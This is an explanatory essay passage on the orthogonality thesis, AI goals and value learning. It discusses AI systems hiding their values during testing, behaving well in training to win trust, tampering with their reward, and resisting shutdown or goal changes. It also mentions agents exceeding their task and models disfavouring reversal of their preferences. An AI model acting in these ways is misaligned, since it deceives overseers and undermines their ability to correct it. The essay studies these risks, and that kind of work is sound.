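A moral realist can begin such an explanation with mathematics. A machine that could defeat humanity would need to know a lot of mathematics, including facts about numbers, which nobody can see or touch. If it can work out by thinking that there is no largest prime, it seems odd that it couldn't also work out that agony is bad. Humans didn't evolve to study mathematics or morality, but their general ability to reason lets them make progress in both. On this view, skill in finding means to an end is one part of a general skill in reasoning, and a mind with only that part would be oddly incomplete.

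Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays seems to support this. The man knows that the day of the week makes no difference to how much something hurts. Parfit stipulated that he has no false beliefs about pain, time or himself, so he has nothing left to learn that would obviously change his mind. If he is irrational, the fault is in what he wants. The example may show that people can criticise goals as irrational, but it also shows how someone could know all the relevant facts and still have such a goal.

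In *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig argues that a general AI may well change its final goal as its understanding of the world develops. His argument doesn't rely on moral truths. He thinks the standard view, that an agent can't rationally change its final goal, makes questionable assumptions about what goals and values are. He also argues that engineers use "autonomy" too weakly, to mean only that a machine can operate without human guidance, while philosophers usually mean the capacity to choose one's own goal or principle of action. In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020), a commentary on Totschnig, Dennis explains why the question matters for AI safety. The belief that a rational agent will never choose to change its goal is one reason for thinking that people must learn to specify friendliness precisely as a utility function.

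De Blanc's work on ontological crises offers some support for Totschnig's view, because when a machine's theory of physics changes, its old goal alone doesn't determine what that goal means under the new theory. But the machine could redefine "paperclip" without coming to care about people.

Critics can also point to machines that learn their goals. The kind Petersen hopes for, which learns human values, would have to compare different accounts of what it should value, which is already a kind of reasoning about ends. It might then notice inconsistencies in those accounts or find reasons to prefer one. Reflection could plausibly shape a complex goal in this way. This offers much less reassurance about a simple goal, because a machine with a settled goal of making paperclips has no need to find out what it should value.

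Dung also discusses the philosopher Peter Railton, who suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethical considerations may depend on each other. Railton cites evidence about the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, developers might be unable to remove a machine's moral sensitivity without seriously damaging its general problem-solving. A superintelligent paperclip maximiser would still be possible, but it would be unlikely to arise by default, and estimates of risk depend on that likelihood.

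Dung's main reply is that moral understanding doesn't bring moral motivation. This is a good answer to the claim that a superintelligence would understand ethics, but a weaker answer to Railton if being "responsive" to ethical considerations includes caring about them. Whether such caring develops alongside general competence is then a question about how minds learn, and evidence from trained systems will be more useful than definitions in answering it.

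### Can a machine know what is right and not care?

Strong internalism holds that sincerely judging killing to be wrong necessarily motivates a person not to kill. If that is true of machines too, a machine that judged killing to be wrong would have some motivation to stop. Strong internalism therefore seems to rule out a machine that is a brilliant moral philosopher and still turns everyone into paperclips.

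Dung thinks this misunderstands internalism. Philosophers have long argued about amoralists, people who understand morality very well in theory but feel no motivation to follow it. An example would be an ethics professor who gives excellent moral advice but doesn't follow it herself. Strong internalists don't usually deny that such a person could exist, but they say that when she calls something wrong, she isn't making a genuine moral judgement. She may be using the word only to report what other people call wrong, or she may lack full competence with it.

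The same description would fit the machine. It could say that killing is wrong, predict every consequence of killing, and then kill. Strong internalists would conclude that it hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but as Dung remarks, this is not comforting.

A critic could answer that a machine unable to make genuine moral judgements isn't superintelligent, because it can't do something that people can do. The critic may be right about the definition, but the machine would still be able to outwit anyone who tried to stop it.

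In his summary of the paper, Dung describes his argument as mostly negative, since it answers objections to the orthogonality thesis but does little to support the thesis directly. His reply also doesn't settle how hard it would be to give a machine good goals on purpose.

Häggström treats the moral route as a matter of probability. Suppose the chance of existential catastrophe would be 10% if the Tall Order were false, and there is a 20% chance that it is true and that the true morality protects humanity. The overall risk would then be 0.8 × 10%, or 8%. The possibility of a moral awakening is a reason to worry somewhat less, but only great confidence in all three claims would justify ignoring the danger.

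### Where might reflection lead?

The debate so far has mostly compared two extreme views, that a machine could keep almost any goal after reflecting and that every sufficiently intelligent machine would arrive at the one true morality. Stuart Armstrong suggested an intermediate possibility to Häggström, who pictures a machine's changing goal as a path through the space of possible goals. The path might end at one of several stable points, depending on the starting goal, or the machine might keep changing its goals forever.

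If a machine revises its goals, similar starting goals might lead to very different stable end points. Developers would then need to find out which end points are good for people and choose a starting goal that leads to one of them, but they wouldn't need to specify the perfect goal. They would have less freedom than if a machine could keep any goal, though revision might correct small mistakes in the starting goal. Nobody has worked out which starting goals lead to which end points, and by the argument for goal-content integrity, "make as many paperclips as possible" could itself be a stable end point.

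The true morality might not favour human survival either. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers what would happen if hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and suffering matter, were objectively correct. A superintelligence that followed it would have strong reasons to convert as much matter as it could into "hedonium", whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are very unlikely to be that arrangement, so it would kill everyone. Bostrom suggests that people who can still choose the machine's values could compromise by giving almost all of the accessible universe to hedonium and keeping the Milky Way for humans and other animals.

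Müller and Cannon accept that objective morality could require human extinction, but say this would undermine the spirit of calling extinction a "risk". Dung similarly thinks that people probably ought not to resist their extinction if it really were morally good. Most people would still want to know about it beforehand. A moral goal can also be as simple as the goal it replaces, since "produce as much pleasure as possible" is about as short as "make as many paperclips as possible". A machine could therefore reflect perfectly, abandon its simple goal for moral reasons, and adopt another simple goal that nobody would survive.

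## Does the complexity of human values still matter if the machine understands them?

A machine would not need to revise its goal if it had understood what people wanted when they gave it one. Many stories about AI risk seem to feature a machine that can outwit all of humanity but misunderstands a plain instruction that a sensible child would understand. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, calls this the "singularity paradox", and the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell have raised similar objections.

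Richard Loosemore made the objection in a 2014 paper about a "maverick nanny", responding to Gary Marcus's example in the *New Yorker* of a computer that is programmed to maximise human pleasure and puts everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. Kaj Sotala (2015), in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, explains Loosemore's point by imagining how people would train such a machine. They ask it to put a red block on a green one, turn off the lights and write a sonnet. Then they ask whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line, and it answers that this wouldn't scan. Each task requires more knowledge of what the programmer has in mind. On this argument, a machine that ignored enough context to interpret "make people happy" as forcibly drugging them would have failed these tests long before, perhaps by writing a sonnet when asked to move a block.

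Loosemore objects that the stories confine the machine's incoherence to one subject. In them, the machine is absurdly wrong about happiness but brilliant at everything else, including stopping people from turning it off. He asks why the fault would be limited to that one subject. He has denied making the cruder argument that a machine too dumb to understand "be friendly" is too dumb to be dangerous.

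### Knowing and caring

The usual reply is that the machine wouldn't misunderstand anything. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a LessWrong post about Loosemore's paper, says that on Yudkowsky's view the machine would understand people's protests about the dopamine drip and know that its programmers now saw its goal as a mistake. It would still carry on, because nobody had programmed it to care about what they meant.

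The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, draws a comparison with humans in its 2017 research agenda. Natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable only because this leads to reproduction. People who learn this don't decide that contraceptives are abhorrent, because understanding the process that made humans doesn't make them feel a duty to serve its purpose.

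This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that understanding an instruction guarantees obedience. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, knowingly went beyond their task. Loosemore's tests can't rule out this kind of failure. A machine that puts the red block on the green one has understood the request, but it may have complied for many different reasons.

The reply also has a slogan, "the genie knows, but doesn't care", from a 2013 essay by Rob Bensinger of MIRI. Matthew Barnett points out in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that people often misread it. Bensinger's genie cares a great deal about the utility function its programmers wrote and pursues it exactly, but it doesn't care what they meant by it.

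In Bensinger's story, programmers write the goal of a "seed" AI, an early system that will improve itself until it is superintelligent. They don't fully understand human values, so the goal contains their mistakes, and the machine keeps pursuing that goal long after it understands human values better than they did. They might try to avoid this by telling the seed to become friendly once it is smart enough to know what that means. But they have to write that instruction in code before the machine knows what "friendly" means. They also can't ask the superintelligence what code to use, because they need the code to build it.

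This is convincing if the machine gets its goal before it gains understanding. Developers reverse that order with language models, training them on a great deal of human writing before training them to follow instructions. Barnett guesses that people at MIRI expected machines to understand language only just before they became generally intelligent, which would be too late for the understanding to help. In 2010, Yudkowsky approvingly quoted a remark that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. Bensinger has since said that neither he nor Yudkowsky predicted that AI would be as good with language as GPT-3 and GPT-4 so early.

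A machine could understand people perfectly before it acquires a goal and still acquire one that ignores them, so reversing the order doesn't refute the slogan. But the reversed order lets developers use the machine's understanding while they are still shaping its goal, which Bensinger's programmers couldn't do. The slogan should then say that the genie *might* not care, since that depends on how training shapes its goal.

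### What were the examples meant to show?

Sotala had previously argued, like others at MIRI, that safe AI was extremely difficult. He came to think that Loosemore was right about the dopamine drip, and that the paper by Muehlhauser and Helm, with its over-literal genies, had mixed up two claims:

- The Indifference Thesis: an AI can harm people without being hostile to them, because it doesn't care about some of the things they care about.
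- The Difficulty Thesis: it is really difficult to get an AI to care about human values in the right way, so even careful developers may fail.

He thinks the genies support the claim about indifference, which most people would accept anyway. People pave over ants' nests because they want houses, not because they dislike ants. But he doesn't think the genies support the claim about difficulty. Nobody can hard-wire a sentence like "maximise human happiness" into a machine, and a machine that interpreted sentences as badly as the genies do would fail its early tests. The concept of human happiness is complicated and depends on context, but the same is true of most concepts, and a capable AI would have to master them anyway.

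He still defends a weaker claim, that human values are harder to learn and internalise than most other concepts. He suggests three ways this could lead to trouble. An AI might become superintelligent before people had finished teaching it human values, and keep the immature values it had. It might have different values and hide them during testing so that nobody would change them. Or it might learn values that matched human ones in every test but extended them to new situations in a way that most people would reject.

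The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has proposed roughly the opposite of that last suggestion. He thinks that a system whose teachers consistently showed it human values as it grew to human-level intelligence, and which had little computing power to spare, would very likely end up with those values. Sotala gives some reasons for doubt:

- Empathy might give people information that a machine lacks. He once spoke to someone with no emotional empathy who had long believed that crying was just a strategy for getting sympathy. This person had nonetheless been socially successful, even charismatic.
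- Many people may behave well only because others hold them to account. A machine that learned from them might also behave well until it had enough power to stop worrying about the consequences.
- People's needs limit how their values change. Concern for animals has to compete with a taste for meat, for example. A machine that doesn't eat might come to value cows' lives as highly as human ones.

The person without empathy is the most useful example, because it shows that someone can behave normally for years while badly mistaken about what other people feel. It also offers some hope, since this person eventually worked out the truth. Sotala replies that a machine might work it out too late, after it had settled on other values. He still expects that some of humanity's brightest people could probably solve the problem of making AI safe if they were cautious and took it seriously.

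### Complexity and fragility

If a machine can learn complicated concepts, it is less obvious why the complexity of human values should matter, since the thesis is only about goals that somebody writes out in full. Arbital illustrates how much such a goal would have to include by imagining someone who tries to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some correction, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person in a simulated world. The person explains that human relationships should be real, so the AI asks what makes a relationship good. Even an intelligent AI would need to ask, because none of the answers follows from the earlier ones.

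Fragility is the separate claim that a small error in the description of human values would destroy most of the value. A shopping list with a hundred items is complex but not fragile, since you can forget the eggs and still buy everything else. A phone number is much shorter, but one wrong digit connects you to a stranger. According to Arbital, human values are more like a very long phone number. If an exact description took 1,000 bytes, an AI with 950 of them might achieve 0% of the possible value rather than 95%. For instance, it might understand everything about a good life except that the person living it must be conscious.

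The missing 50 bytes are 400 bits, so there are 2⁴⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰, ways to fill them in, far too many for a machine to find the right one by guessing. But this doesn't show that most of the wrong guesses would be disastrous. The argument relies on examples for that claim, such as a mind with no sense of boredom or no interest in whether its experiences are real. Katja Grace has pointed out that these are rather specific ways of being slightly different. A small change to how much someone values jazz would presumably do much less harm.

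Fragility also depends on how much the machine changes. A neighbour who never gets bored is no threat to anyone, but the same lack of boredom would matter far more in a machine that was reorganising the whole world around its idea of the best experience.

Another reason to worry is that moral skill may not generalise as well as factual skill. Humans evolved to find fruit and to notice who was plotting against them, and ended up able to understand general relativity. Arbital's explanation is that finding the truth has a simple core, which is to prefer simple hypotheses that fit the evidence. If values have no such core, an AI that does the right thing in three kinds of situation may do the wrong thing in a fourth. Arbital recommends suspicion of an AI that produces correct moral answers without an apparent source, since it may have learned to say whatever makes its programmers trust it. Language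 models, however, learn from an enormous amount of human writing about what is good and bad, so a correct answer from one of them is less suspicious, although it still doesn't reveal the model's goal.

The complexity of human values means that a good goal must contain a lot, so fewer of the possible goals are good. It doesn't mean that a dangerous machine would need complex values or have trouble understanding ours.

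### What did GPT-4 change?

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what people meant. Barnett argued later that year that people at MIRI should therefore think alignment was easier than they had expected. The argument that followed was long and often confused, partly because it involved three different achievements:

- Understanding human values: a machine can work out what people would want.
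- Identifying them: people have a function they can actually use, which rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would.
- Caring about them: the machine's own goal is to bring about what people value.

Barnett claims that GPT-4 had made a lot of progress on identifying human values, which MIRI had described as hard. He accepts that MIRI always expected a superintelligence to understand these values, and he doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about them. Identifying them takes more than a machine that understands them, because such a machine might lie about them or say nothing, whereas people can ask GPT-4 about an outcome and get a usable answer.

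Barnett's historical evidence includes a 2017 talk by Nate Soares of MIRI about the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's instructions left out other things he cared about. Barnett didn't expect AI systems of the near future to fail dramatically at tasks like this. A year after making this argument, he put his main point more simply, saying that many people on LessWrong around 2015 expected an AI to follow a slightly wrong goal rigidly to its logical extreme, but language models usually follow instructions as people intend.

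The dispute extends to one of Yudkowsky's best-known essays, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). It describes the Outcome Pump, an imaginary device that brings about whatever outcome its user specifies. If your mother is trapped in a burning building and you ask for her to be further from its centre, the device may throw her out of it. You wanted her alive and unhurt, but you didn't specify that. Many readers took this as a prediction that AI would lack common sense, which Yudkowsky denied in a note added in May 2024. He wrote that the essay was about how much information human values contain, and that the example wasn't about an AI. The amount of information matters to the larger argument because it affects what a superintelligence would have to *want*, not what it could understand.

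A comment in the discussion that followed illustrates the distinction with an arbitrary figure of 13,333 bits of information that have to get into a machine's preferences. Getting them into its beliefs is a different task, which a superintelligence could presumably manage for itself. The number of bits also doesn't measure how hard it is to get them into the preferences, which might be as easy as having people type in 13,333 yes-or-no answers.

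Barnett replied that he had never accused MIRI of expecting AI to misunderstand people. He argued that if the complexity of human values makes it harder to get an AI to care about them, then a function that rates outcomes should make it easier. The AI would only need the short goal of maximising the function's rating, rather than a long list of human values, much as a machine with a good world model can refer to paperclips in 20 bits.

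Yudkowsky answered that nobody can connect a function directly to an AI's goals, because the function has to exist as something physical. If it is a person pressing a button, for example, the AI may find that drugging the person, or building a robot to seize the button, also produces a high rating. This is reward tampering again. Barnett was more optimistic that people could stay in control of the ratings. He thinks evaluating an answer is generally easier than producing one, and that people could use AI tools without goals of their own to help them check.

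Another commenter objected that "dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers what is good" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Someone replied that a stranger on the phone would be slower and less intelligent than the machine and wouldn't know the context, while a language model inside the machine could share all the machine's knowledge. Those are advantages, and so is getting millions of ratings cheaply. But the telephone example shows that the length of the instruction is not the only difficulty.

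### Would a good judge be good enough?

Soares thought GPT-4's answers were irrelevant. He wrote that the hard part is finding a goal that remains good when an extremely powerful machine pursues it as far as it can, rather than knowing to call an ambulance when Alice is in labour and your car has a flat tyre. He doesn't think ordinary people can describe such a goal directly, so a machine that judges as well as they do wouldn't solve the problem.

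An example shows why he wants a higher standard. Suppose one plan in every 1,000 is terrible but gets a perfect score from a judge, human or machine. Someone who asks about ten plans has about a 1% chance of running into such a plan. A machine that searches a million plans for the highest score will find about 1,000 of them. Unless many good plans also get perfect scores, it will probably choose a terrible one. The judge is equally good in both cases, but the machine is effectively searching for the judge's mistakes.

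Barnett thinks this standard is unreasonable and stricter than the one in the older essays. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* refers to the judgements "you would make", which suggests that an ordinary person's judgements would be enough. He asked for a prediction of a moral reasoning task that people could do but AI models still couldn't by, say, 2028.

Soares eventually said he didn't expect the next generation of models, if trained only on data up to 1990, to invent the idea of indirect goals when asked what superintelligent machines should do. An indirect goal gives the machine a way to find out what is good, for instance by working out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Soares admitted that inventing this idea was only loosely related to the ability he had in mind. He also said that choosing a goal isn't that hard if indirect goals work, though they have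 to refer to the right thing. If the goal refers to a model's picture of how people reflect, small flaws in that picture could lead to very different conclusions. He thinks it is much harder to make an AI pursue any chosen goal at all.

Barnett has the stronger case about ordinary instructions. It was reasonable to read the stories of the broom and the burning building as warnings that machines would take requests too literally, and language models have done far better than that. Soares is more convincing about a machine that searches without limit for the highest score. How much his argument matters in practice depends on whether people build such machines. A system that proposes a few plans and waits for someone to approve one demands far less of the judge.

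GPT-4's success also doesn't show that human values are simple, and Barnett doesn't claim it does. One commenter estimated that GPT-4 was about 1,000 times the size of the human genome. If human values come mainly from the genome, as Yudkowsky has suggested, it is no surprise that the model had room for them.

### What if human values were simple?

We can test how much the risk argument depends on the complexity of human values by supposing that those values are simple, for example that everyone on Earth wants nothing except as much diamond as possible.

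Most of the argument would still hold. A machine could still have the goal of making paperclips, it would still have reasons to resist being switched off, and it would be just as hard to control. Developers trying to build even a diamond maximiser would have to deal with reward tampering and changes in the machine's theory of physics.

A commenter on Arbital's article similarly argues that even if every human were certain of wanting only diamond, we wouldn't be ready to commit irrevocably to one exact specification of it. A reply adds that the same goes for modest tasks. It might still be hard to get an AI to paint all the cars pink without filling the galaxy with pink cars, or to pause when somebody presses the pause button.

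If people valued only diamond, the danger of leaving something out of the machine's goal would disappear. Omitting freedom or friendship would not matter, because nobody would care about them. The goal would also be easier to check, and a partly successful machine would be less of a disaster, since half the possible diamond would be worth half as much as all of it.

Complexity adds little to the argument that an AI won't have human values by luck. If a goal takes N bits to specify and each bit is set by a coin toss, the chance of hitting it is 1 in 2ᴺ. That is 1 in 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ for a goal of 1,000 bytes, but even a goal of 20 bits has only about a one in a million chance. Developers don't choose goals at random, however. Complexity matters most if they have limited control over a machine's goals, because they might then be able to give it a simple goal but not a complicated one.

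It also matters less if the developers have no control at all. Someone in the discussion compared this to growing meat from cells. Suppose the right cells need 500 particular gene variants, and a researcher publishes a formula that scores any genome. The formula is easy to refer to, but it doesn't help anyone who can't edit the cells. A critic replied that this comparison is out of date because there are now several plausible ways to use what an AI has learned to steer its behavior.

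Human values might be simple. Wei Dai, a regular contributor to LessWrong, asked why people there were so sure they weren't. He accepted that people *seem* to want many different things, but thought that some of these wants might be habits they would give up if they thought carefully. He tested this on boredom, Yudkowsky's own example, by asking himself why he wouldn't want a future in which everyone happily repeated the same experience. His main reason was a dislike of things that look too easy. He suspected that this came from wanting to seem like someone who enjoys a challenge, and he didn't think that was a good basis for his real values.

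Others replied that few people would give up sympathy so readily, and that holding some values includes wanting to keep them. Someone who loves their children, for example, doesn't want to stop. Another commenter argued that even the simplest moral theories have hidden complexity. A utilitarian who wants to maximise pleasure has to decide what counts as pleasure, whether two identical minds count twice, how to compare infinite worlds, and whether a program becomes ten times more valuable when it stores a bigger number in its memory. Changing any one of these answers could lead to a completely different future.

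Dai also discussed a machine that makes a cheeseburger on request. It should do this without burning down the world or killing the neighbour's dog for meat, so it seems to need a lot of information about people. Dai suggested a crude alternative, a goal that penalised any significant effect outside a certain area except the delivery of a cheeseburger. This goal would not protect a dog inside the area. He added that even if particular tasks did need complicated goals, what he ultimately wanted might still be simpler than instructions for doing one task and leaving everything else alone.

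If he is right, people might discover the correct goal within a few decades and write it directly into a machine. But they would have to be very sure of it first. As one reader pointed out to Dai, if human values are simple but we don't know what they are, our knowledge of them is still complicated, and we would have to give the machine that knowledge.

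## Does current training produce simple goals or complex ones?

Even if a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is possible and would keep its goal through any amount of reflection, no one might ever build one. To train their most capable systems, developers choose a score, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside a neural network to raise it, so developers don't write the goals in themselves. That procedure might tend to produce one simple goal, a large collection of values, or nothing worth calling a goal. The orthogonality thesis is about what could exist, so it can't settle which of these outcomes is likely.

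### The score and the goal

The training objective is the score that training pushes a system to raise. The system only needs habits, preferences or plans that led to high scores during training, and doesn't have to care about the score itself.

Suppose developers train a factory robot by giving it one point per paperclip. During training, it can make paperclips only when the hopper is full of wire, the machinery is clear and the supervisor hasn't paused the line. One robot might learn to want paperclips, while another might learn to want full hoppers, clear machinery and a satisfied supervisor, and not care about paperclips. Both would earn the same number of points. Their behavior would differ only in a new setting, such as a warehouse with plenty of wire and hoppers but no machines, where the second robot would keep filling hoppers.

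Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, write the gap between what developers intend and what a system does on average as a sum:

Bias = Bias(mesa) + Bias(spec).

Bias(spec) is the distance between the objective developers intended and the one they used, and Bias(mesa) is the distance between the objective they used and the system's average behaviour. If the developers want clips 30 mm long, but the score peaks at 32 mm and the robot makes clips that average 35 mm, then Bias(spec) is 2, Bias(mesa) is 3 and the total is 5. The error is entirely Bias(spec) in the popular version of the paperclip story, where someone carelessly asks for paperclips, but it is Bias(mesa) in Yudkowsky's version, where training produces a goal that nobody chose.

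A simple objective can produce a complicated model. Language models spend most of their training just guessing the next word of a text, yet *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* points out that with suitable prompts the finished models can act like many different characters, some much more goal-directed than others.

### Would a more intelligent system have a simpler goal?

In 2024 the AI researcher Richard Ngo set out a case for expecting simple goals. He was trying to put Yudkowsky's view into terms that made sense to him, and he didn't claim to endorse the result. It has three steps:

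1. Intelligence requires compression. Someone who recognises a cat in a photograph can store "cat" and a few details instead of every pixel, and a scientific law does the same for thousands of measurements.
2. The simplest goals are sums over many small parts, with no narrow limits on where they apply.
3. If compression affects goals as well as beliefs, very intelligent systems will end up with goals of this kind, such as filling the universe with tiny identical objects.

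A goal is more complex when it depends on how things fit together. To count the paperclips in 100 factories, a machine can count each factory separately and add up the results. To judge whether 100 buildings make a good town, it has to consider how they fit together, and there are 4,950 pairs of buildings, plus larger groups. Limits also add complexity. If a goal applies only "in this room", someone has to decide whether the doorway counts, while a goal that applies "everywhere" needs no such decision. Ngo calls these arguments about simplicity vague and speculative.

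A robot that filled the factory with useless objects during training would score badly, but Ngo argues that this may not prevent the third step, because a system that knows it is in training may behave well to win people's trust. Its behaviour would then depend very little on its final goal, so training would no longer penalise changes to that goal, and any pressure towards simplicity could alter it. He compares such a system to utilitarians who begin with many values, such as honesty and dignity, and come to treat them all as rough guides to producing pleasure.

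The doubtful part is the move from compressed beliefs to compressed goals. One reader imagined a crude AI that has to pick a number from 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. As it becomes more intelligent, it learns the concept of an even number. It can now store its goal more briefly as "pick an even number", but the goal hasn't changed, because the AI will accept exactly the same numbers as before.

Ngo answered that some goals don't translate so neatly. Someone who believes the Earth is flat may want to reach its edge. After learning that the Earth is round, they could keep that goal only by holding on to an imaginary physics in which the Earth has an edge. It would be more natural to want something simple in the new picture, such as going into space. De Blanc had described this kind of ontological crisis, and Ngo added the claim that the translation will favour simple results.

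Another reader pointed out that more intelligent creatures also think about more things. A dog's goals seem more complex than a single-celled organism's, and a mathematician may want to prove theorems that most people couldn't state. Each goal might take less space to store even as the whole collection of goals grew.

Ngo raised further difficulties with his own argument. Heavily compressed knowledge is slow to use, which is why chemists don't derive every reaction from particle physics. And a park ranger who learns the theory of evolution keeps what she knows about the local deer but organises it better. Ngo therefore settled on the weaker claim that intelligence makes representations more systematic. He argued that this would still affect goals, because an agent with many conflicting goals and no rule for settling the conflicts will struggle to act consistently. But he also thought that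 an AI would resist large changes to its goals, and this goal-content integrity protects complicated goals as well as simple ones.

Even if the compression argument is right, it doesn't particularly favour goals like making paperclips, since a 20-bit pointer could specify "human flourishing" just as well. Compression might favour goals that use one concept over goals that use fifty. It could favour worthless goals over good ones only if it applied to something more basic than the machine's own concepts, such as a physical description of the goal, and nobody has shown that training compresses goals in this way.

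### Many values from one reward

Shard theory predicts the opposite. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who also worked on the power-seeking theorems, proposed it in 2022 to explain how people come to value things. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes someone whose brain produces a reward when a friend smiles. The reward strengthens whatever thoughts led up to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. After enough of these episodes, the person has a "friendship" shard, an influence on decisions that becomes active in the right circumstances.

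A single reward can create several such influences. *Shard theory is it true for humans* retells the theory's other standard example, in which a baby who likes the taste of juice learns to grab the pouch, then to crawl to where it can see the pouch, then to keep track of where the pouch might be. Developers also use rewards to train AI, so similar things could happen inside a machine. The robot that learned to want full hoppers and a contented supervisor would be a simple case. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Pope discussed whether superhuman AI would look like a ruthless, consistent optimiser or more like a mishmash of desires that different situations bring out.

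Twin studies count against shard theory as an account of people, because they suggest that genes explain part of the variation in human biases. This matters less for AI, since a neural network usually starts with random numbers and inherits no instincts. A more serious problem is that the theory doesn't precisely define a shard, so it is hard to look inside a network and check how many shards it has, or whether they keep their influence as the system becomes more capable.

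A robot with several values might not keep them separate. Suppose it has to choose between clearing a jam and pleasing a supervisor who wants to go home. If it meets thousands of these conflicts, it could develop a general rule for trading one value against the other, and would then begin to look like an agent with a single utility function. That function would still contain both values. Shard theory and Ngo's argument agree that conflicts may make an agent more consistent, but consistency doesn't require the agent to value only paperclips.

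### Goals and skills that develop together

In a design like Petersen's, the world model and the utility function are separate, so someone could replace the goal "paperclips" with "staples" without changing anything else. Beren Millidge argues in *Orthogonality is expensive* that trained systems often don't work like this.

Millidge distinguishes two kinds of orthogonality. Orthogonality in design means that people could build a highly intelligent system for any goal, which is close to Bostrom's thesis. Orthogonality at runtime, which is the subject of Millidge's argument, means that a finished system could switch to any other goal while operating.

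Planning from scratch before every action takes a lot of computation. Many systems avoid it by learning directly which actions tend to earn reward. A courier who drives to the same airport every day stops consulting a map and knows where to turn. This is fast, but it won't help much when a customer wants to go to the harbour. In the same way, what a system learns for one reward may be useless for another. Some systems go further and learn only the facts that affect their reward. A courier who learned this way wouldn't know there was a harbour. Millidge concludes that complete flexibility is one extreme of a trade-off, and that developers will often give up some flexibility to save computation.

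His argument makes it harder to imagine a machine gaining general abilities because it was rewarded for making paperclips. Training on paperclips alone would probably produce skill at making them in one sort of factory. To get broad abilities, developers would have to train on a broad range of tasks, and each task could instill different values. This is one possible reason why, as Dung suggests, only some rewards may be able to produce general ability.

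Several readers replied that the orthogonality thesis is about design, and Millidge agreed that he needed another name for his idea. One reader also argued that his point isn't very comforting. If systems most easily acquire goals that suit their training, a chatbot will easily learn to be good company, but a system trained to win long strategic games will easily learn to seek power.

Language models acquire broad knowledge before developers train them for particular purposes, and another reader suggested that they can pursue almost any goal a human might plausibly have. A developer could therefore take a model that has already learned about physics, banking and people, and train it further on one narrow task. This looks like the easiest way to combine general ability with a simple goal.

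Fine-tuning experiments suggest that training a model on a narrow task doesn't reliably limit the effects to that task. In emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues brought to wide attention in 2025, narrow fine-tuning makes a model misbehave on questions far outside what it was trained on. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the misbehaviour as broad but uneven across questions. They tested whether different training schedules could teach a model the narrow task equally well without the wider damage, and found no strong cases. They also found that a model's internal activity in response to a question, recorded before the narrow training, could help predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards.

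The results fit better with narrow training shifting a large set of existing tendencies than with it installing a single goal. If it had installed a narrow goal, the rest of the model's behaviour should have changed much less. If it had installed one new goal that governed everything, the misbehaviour might have been more consistent. This is a problem for developers who expect a small change in training to have only small effects, but it also makes the single-minded paperclip maximiser seem a less natural product of fine-tuning.

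### Do language models have consistent preferences?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models' choices were coherent enough to count as a value system. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They then asked 23 models, 18 of them open-source, which outcome in each pair they would prefer. They also swapped the order of the options, since a model might favour whichever came first.

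A model's answers can vary from one attempt to the next, so the researchers gave each outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which measures how much its utility fluctuates. The probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is then

P(*x* ≻ *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal, bell-shaped distribution. For example, if the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the fraction is 1 and the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

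The larger the model, the better this formula predicted its choices. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of sets of three options, but the rate in the largest models was below 1%. Larger models' ratings of gambles also came closer to the expected utility of the possible results. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-rated option more than 60% of the time.

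Some findings resemble instrumental convergence. In 20 small scenarios, larger models tended to rate a situation more highly if it was likely to lead to a good outcome, and this pattern disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities. Larger models also gave lower ratings to futures in which their strong preferences had been reversed, as goal-content integrity would predict. Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes. Larger models were more opposed to gaining power by coercion.

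These results support the idea that AI systems become more consistent as they become more capable, but not that their goals become simple. The fitted description of one model has 1,000 numbers, an average and a variance for each of the 500 outcomes. A paperclip maximiser would pass the same consistency tests, but its ratings would all follow from the number of paperclips. The models' ratings covered politics, money, human lives and the welfare of AI systems. Some were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. A complex set of values with something badly wrong in it is closer to Yudkowsky's worry about fragility than to a single plain goal.

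It is also unclear how far these preferences affect what models do. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the method with seven newer models and four subjects: religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices kept aside for testing, and the worst of the 28 fits predicted 88.9%. But the paper's subtitle describes "A Utility-Behavior Gap in Large Language Models". A system can rank outcomes consistently when asked without working to bring about the ones it ranks highest.

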